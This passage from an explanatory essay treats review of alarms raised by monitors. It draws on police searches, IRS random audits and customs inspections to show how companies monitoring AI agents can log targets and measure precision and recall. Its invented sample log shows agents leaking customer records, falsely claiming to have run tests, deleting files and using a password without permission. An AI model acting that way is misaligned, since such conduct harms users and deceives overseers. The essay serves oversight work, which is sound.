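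Hindsight can affect judges' decisions. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome affected judges' rulings on whether someone had been negligent. In another of the 2005 tests, some judges learned damaging information about a defendant that the prosecution had promised not to use against him. Even those who refused the prosecution's request to increase his sentence because of it gave him an average of 85.9 months in prison, compared with 78 months from judges who never heard the information.

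Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may assess searches with rules of thumb, such as distrusting an officer's vague claim to have smelled drugs. A rule like that gives the same answer whatever the search finds. That would fit the 2011 experiments, in which knowing the outcome distorted the judges' estimates of what the search was likely to find but did not change their rulings. Someone reviewing a monitor's alarms usually has no case law to rely on and has to make the kind of estimate that hindsight distorted.

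## How can the two kinds of finding be kept apart?

Someone who knows what a search found will struggle to judge what it was meant to find, so investigators should record their suspicion before the search begins.

### Write down the target first

British police rules already tie each search to a particular object. The Home Office's *PACE Code A 2023* (2023), the code of practice for searches, requires an officer to genuinely suspect that they will find the object the search power covers. College of Policing guidance says the search record must name the article the officer was looking for, such as an offensive weapon.

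A record of what a search was for is less reliable if it is written after the result is known. The UK's *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* lets an officer who can't write the record on the spot complete it after the search. An officer who looked for a knife and found cannabis could then write "drugs" as the object, and nobody reading the form would notice. An officer with a body-worn camera could prevent this in a few seconds by saying aloud what they are looking for before they start. A company that monitors AI agents can save each alert in a form that reviewers can't edit, which also takes a few seconds.

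The target must also be specific enough to be wrong, such as "the agent sent customer records to an address outside the company" rather than "something is off in this transcript", which could hardly be wrong. It helps to state what would disprove the claim, for example that the address belongs to the company.

Even when a form requires a reason, staff may still define targets so broadly that anything fits. The Legal Aid Society's *New Monitor Report Confirms Years of Unconstitutional Policing by NYPD Specialized Units* (2026) says that New York's court-appointed police monitor found recurring boilerplate and vague descriptions in officers' stop reports. The Society, which provides free lawyers, is a critic of the police, but the problem it describes is plausible.

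Applying the same description to randomly chosen cases can show whether a target is too broad. If "unauthorised action" fits 30% of random transcripts and 35% of the transcripts a monitor flags, the monitor is only slightly better than random selection at finding it.

A target can also be too narrow. If an officer expects a kitchen knife and finds a flick knife, most people would call the suspicion correct. The record can include both a category (a bladed weapon) and the details, as long as someone decides in advance which one will be scored.

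### Finish looking for it

An officer who is looking for a gun but stops searching after finding cannabis doesn't know whether there was also a gun, so the record needs to allow "not established" as well as "present" and "absent" for the item sought. It also needs to allow several findings per search. The Home Office keeps only the first outcome of each search, such as an arrest, and a log that kept only the first finding would omit anything found later.

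Finishing the check takes extra time. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts about leaks, reviewers found other misconduct in 160. If they would otherwise have stopped reading there, and finishing takes another 15 minutes per transcript, the rule adds 40 hours of review a year.

Under pressure, staff may mark a check as complete when it isn't. Asking them to list what they checked ("all uploads and emails") makes this harder, though not impossible. The rule also gives an officer who has ruled out a gun no reason to keep searching for other things.

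### Let someone else compare the finding with the suspicion

Whoever raised the alarm has an interest in its success, so someone else should decide whether the finding matches the target. Reviews of police encounters in New York show how much the choice of reviewer can matter. The court-appointed monitor, Denerstein (2026), reports in *Compliance Snapshot of NYPD’s Stop, Frisk, and Search Practices* what share of encounters each level of reviewer judged unlawful in the last quarter of 2025.

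| Reviewer | Stops | Frisks | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court-appointed monitor | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Police department's audit unit | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| Officers' own command | 7% | 16% | 11% |
| Officers' direct supervisor | 2% | 8% | 8% |

These reviewers judged whether the police had acted lawfully, not whether a finding matched a suspicion. But direct supervisors found only a third as many unlawful searches as the monitor did, so they would probably be lenient in judging matches too.

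Training can narrow such gaps. Denerstein (2026) reports in *2025 End of Year Monitor Update* that the audit unit was once far more lenient than the monitor, but its results moved closer to the monitor's after the two teams worked together. Even a good review achieves little if nobody acts on it. In the first half of 2025, the audit unit judged 305 stops unlawful, but local commands took no action on 97 of them and rejected the verdict on 29.

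A reviewer should assess the grounds for suspicion before seeing what the search found, and then judge whether the finding matches the target. In the New York figures, 73% of lawful searches led to an arrest, compared with 19% of unlawful ones. Well-founded searches may succeed more often, and some searches are lawful because the officer has already made an arrest. But reviewers may also judge the grounds more kindly when they know that a search succeeded. Hiding the result until they have assessed the grounds would prevent this.

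In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had people check the answer key for a test of AI monitors. After a double review, the reviewers agreed on 447 of 484 items in one part of the test (92.4%), 468 of 500 in another (93.6%) and 93 of 100 in the last. These figures describe agreement at the end of the process, and the reviewers were often checking explanations that a model had drafted. Reviewers who start without a draft will probably agree less, as the two security experts in an earlier study did.

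A second reviewer needs to check whether the finding matches the alarm only when an alarm led to a finding, as 200 of the 1,000 alerts about leaks did. Reading a small sample of the rest would show how often the first reviewer overlooked a leak.

This comparison also answers the objection that staff fill in the link by default, as some British forces' systems do with the reason for arrest. Officers should record what they were looking for and what they found, rather than whether the two were linked, on a form with no answer already selected. Someone else should then make the comparison. The Home Office describes records that link the outcome to a search for a weapon but list no weapon among the property found. A reviewer with both fields would notice the conflict.

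### Publish both rates

Once the log separates the two kinds of finding, publishing target precision beside the any-finding rate takes almost no extra work. The leak monitor's entry would show 1,000 alerts, with something found in 20% and a leak found in 4%. Readers can then see the value of the extra findings without mistaking them for accuracy. Reporting each type of alarm separately would keep a change in the mix of alarms from looking like an improvement.

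Without a record of the reasons, an agency can publish only the broader figure. US law requires the Department of Homeland Security to report how well its secondary examinations, which are more thorough checks at the border, detect major violators. The GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026) found that the department instead reports measures such as seizures divided by referrals for baggage and agriculture checks. Officials said the required measure would need data on the reasons for examinations, which they lacked.

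Both rates will still be too high if searches that find nothing go unrecorded. In a small audit in New York in late 2025, Denerstein found that officers had failed to file a report for 7 of 38 stops.

### Inspect some cases at random

Random inspections show what investigators would find without any alarm. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run them for decades, currently through its National Research Program. In the traditional method, described in the GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS sorts tax returns into groups by features such as income and self-employment, then picks returns at random within each group. It uses the results to estimate unpaid tax and improper payments, and to update the models it uses to select returns for ordinary audits.

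People chosen for random audits bear much of the burden. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *Compensate Taxpayers for “No Change” National Research Program Audits* (2024) lists professional fees, time spent gathering documents, and stress. It calls these taxpayers "guinea pigs" and recommends paying those whose audits change nothing. In 1995 a congressional committee proposed a tax credit of up to $3,000 for them, but the proposal failed and the IRS came under pressure to stop the audits. The IRS could then no longer update its formulas for choosing whom to audit, which probably led to more fruitless audits of honest taxpayers.

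The programme has since shrunk from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to about 4,000 for 2021. Only 1,500 of the 4,000 were meant to represent taxpayers in general. An AI model selected the other 2,500, favouring returns likely to lead to a large tax change. These audits may be useful, but they can't supply a background rate on their own because the returns were chosen for their expected errors.

Examiners can miss violations even in a perfect random sample. The IRS adjusts its estimates for these missed violations, and GAO reports that the adjustment raises estimated underreporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion a year. The adjustment is uncertain, but it suggests that a background rate based only on detected violations can be far too low.

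US customs officers used random inspections to test their suspicions. In a programme called COMPEX, they thoroughly examined about 12,000 randomly chosen passengers a year at each large port. According to the GAO's *Customs and INS* (2001), the customs service estimated that its targeted inspections in fiscal 2000 were 15.6 times as effective as random ones at airports and 12.6 times as effective at land borders.

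Random inspections can also be used to estimate recall, which alarms alone can't provide. The GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes the method. Suppose officers catch 150 violators and wave through a million other travellers. If random checks find violations among 0.085% of those waved through, about 850 violators got past, so recall is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%. The actual estimates for fiscal 2000 were 15.3% at land borders and 20.4% at airports.

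GAO doubted those figures because the inspections weren't properly random or thorough. One inspector who watched two queues always picked from the same one. At San Ysidro, on the Mexican border, the programme left out pedestrians and bus passengers, about a third of travellers. Inspectors there examined one car only briefly and apparently skipped the required interview and computer checks. As with SPOT, cursory checks of the random group make the alarms seem better than they are.

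COMPEX later made its selections by computer, which solves the problem of selection but not the problem of how success is defined. Its "major violations" include drug arrests, illegal weapons, undeclared currency and some agricultural offences. If an officer suspects drugs and finds undeclared currency, the search still counts as a success. In 2026 officials told GAO that COMPEX would not run that fiscal year and that they didn't know when it would resume.

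### How many random cases?

For a simple random sample, the number of cases needed is:

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

Here r is the expected rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 gives 95% confidence. For a background rate of 10% and a margin of two percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0004, or about 864. Halving the margin to one point requires a sample four times as large, about 3,460. Estimating the rate separately for several groups requires a separate sample for each.

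If reading a transcript takes ten minutes, 864 transcripts take 144 hours, which a company can afford.

The sample is far too small for a rare target. An analyst would need about 96,000 cases to estimate a rate of 0.1% to within one-fifth of that rate, the same relative accuracy. US customs officials gave a similar reason for not extending COMPEX to lorries. Violations were less frequent among lorries, so officials would have needed many inspections, and each would have taken longer than a car inspection and held up trade.

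### Plant cases with a known answer

When real targets are rare, testers can create some. The customs agency's covert testers try to get through checkpoints with false documents or hidden contraband. Because they know what they planted, they can measure recall directly and check whether an officer identified the right problem.

Such tests are expensive, and agencies may run too few. GAO counted 213 at land borders over six years, 135 of which were never included in a wider analysis. Only seven tested radiation detection. GAO could not publish the results, but even a perfect score on all seven would be compatible with a true recall of 59%.

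Success on planted cases may not carry over to real traffic, and the simplest reason is that the base rate differs. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of clean transcripts. In a test where half the transcripts contain a leak, 99% of its flags are correct. If one real transcript in 10,000 contains a leak, only 0.9% of its flags are correct with the same error rates.

Planted cases may also be easier to recognise than real ones, or difficult in a different way. Sun and colleagues made five changes to each of 100 software projects so that the code no longer did what its documentation said. Every change passed the project's existing tests but failed a new one written to expose it. Monitors had to identify the changes and point to the evidence. In another part of the study, they reviewed 100 real sessions with coding agents and had to spot decisions that a user should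 check.

When the models read the original material without extra help, GLM-5.3 beat GPT-5.6 Luna on all three scores for the planted changes, by 0.16 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the real sessions, Luna led on all three, by 0.02 to 0.08. Luna's lead is small enough to be chance, and the tasks also differed in that one involved reading code and the other reading transcripts. But a company that chose GLM-5.3 for its large lead on planted changes could not count on it to lead in real sessions.

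Planted cases can test the reviewers too. A company could add an alert that reports a leak when the transcript contains no leak but contains a false claim about testing. If the reviewer logs the alert as a confirmed leak, the log is unreliable. The company must remove all planted cases before it calculates the published rates.

### When there are too few targets

An alarm about something rare may have only a few successes a year, and managers may be tempted to add unrelated findings to get a larger number. This gives a more precise estimate of how often the alarm leads to any finding, rather than how often it detects what it is meant to detect.

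Combining several years of results gives a more precise estimate. In 2007 the IRS began to combine its random audits over rolling three-year periods, which allowed a smaller sample each year. Suppose a monitor raises 50 alarms a year and two are correct. The 95% confidence interval for its target precision runs from about 0.5% to 14%. After three such years, with six correct alarms out of 150, it runs from 1.5% to 8.5%. But a monitor may change within three years, so the combined figure could describe a version that no longer exists.

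For some targets, such as terrorist attacks, even decades of records would not be enough. An honest report would then give the number of targets found, even if zero, and the results on planted cases.

### A sample log

This invented entry comes from a company that monitors its AI agents for leaks of customer data.

| When | Field | Entry 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Before review | Target | The agent sent customer records outside the company |
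| Before review | Grounds | Upload to an unfamiliar address at step 41 |
| Before review | What would disprove it | The company owns every address that received customer records |
| During review | Checks completed | All uploads, emails and messages |
| During review | Target found? | Absent: the company owns the address, and no records went elsewhere |
| During review | Other findings | The agent claimed to have run tests that it never ran |
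| After review | Second reviewer | Agrees that there was no leak |
| After review | Labels for retraining | Leak: no. False claim: yes |

Here are ten entries from the same log, all for alerts about leaks.

| Entry | Leak | Did the stated grounds lead to it? | Other finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | Yes | None |
| 2 | Absent | – | None |
| 3 | Absent | – | Deleted files without permission |
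| 4 | Absent | – | None |
| 5 | Present | No | None |
| 6 | Absent | – | None |
| 7 | Absent | – | False claim about tests |
| 8 | Absent | – | False claim about tests |
| 9 | Not established | – | Used a password without permission |
| 10 | Absent | – | None |

Reviewers found something in six of the ten entries (1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9), so the any-finding rate is 60%. They found a leak in two (1 and 5), so target precision is 20%. It would be 30% if entry 9 also involved a leak, but the reviewer could not tell because part of the transcript was missing.

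Entry 5 is a chance detection, so only one alert in ten was right for its stated reason. But ten entries are far too few to judge the monitor, because the 95% confidence interval for its target precision runs from about 3% to 56%.
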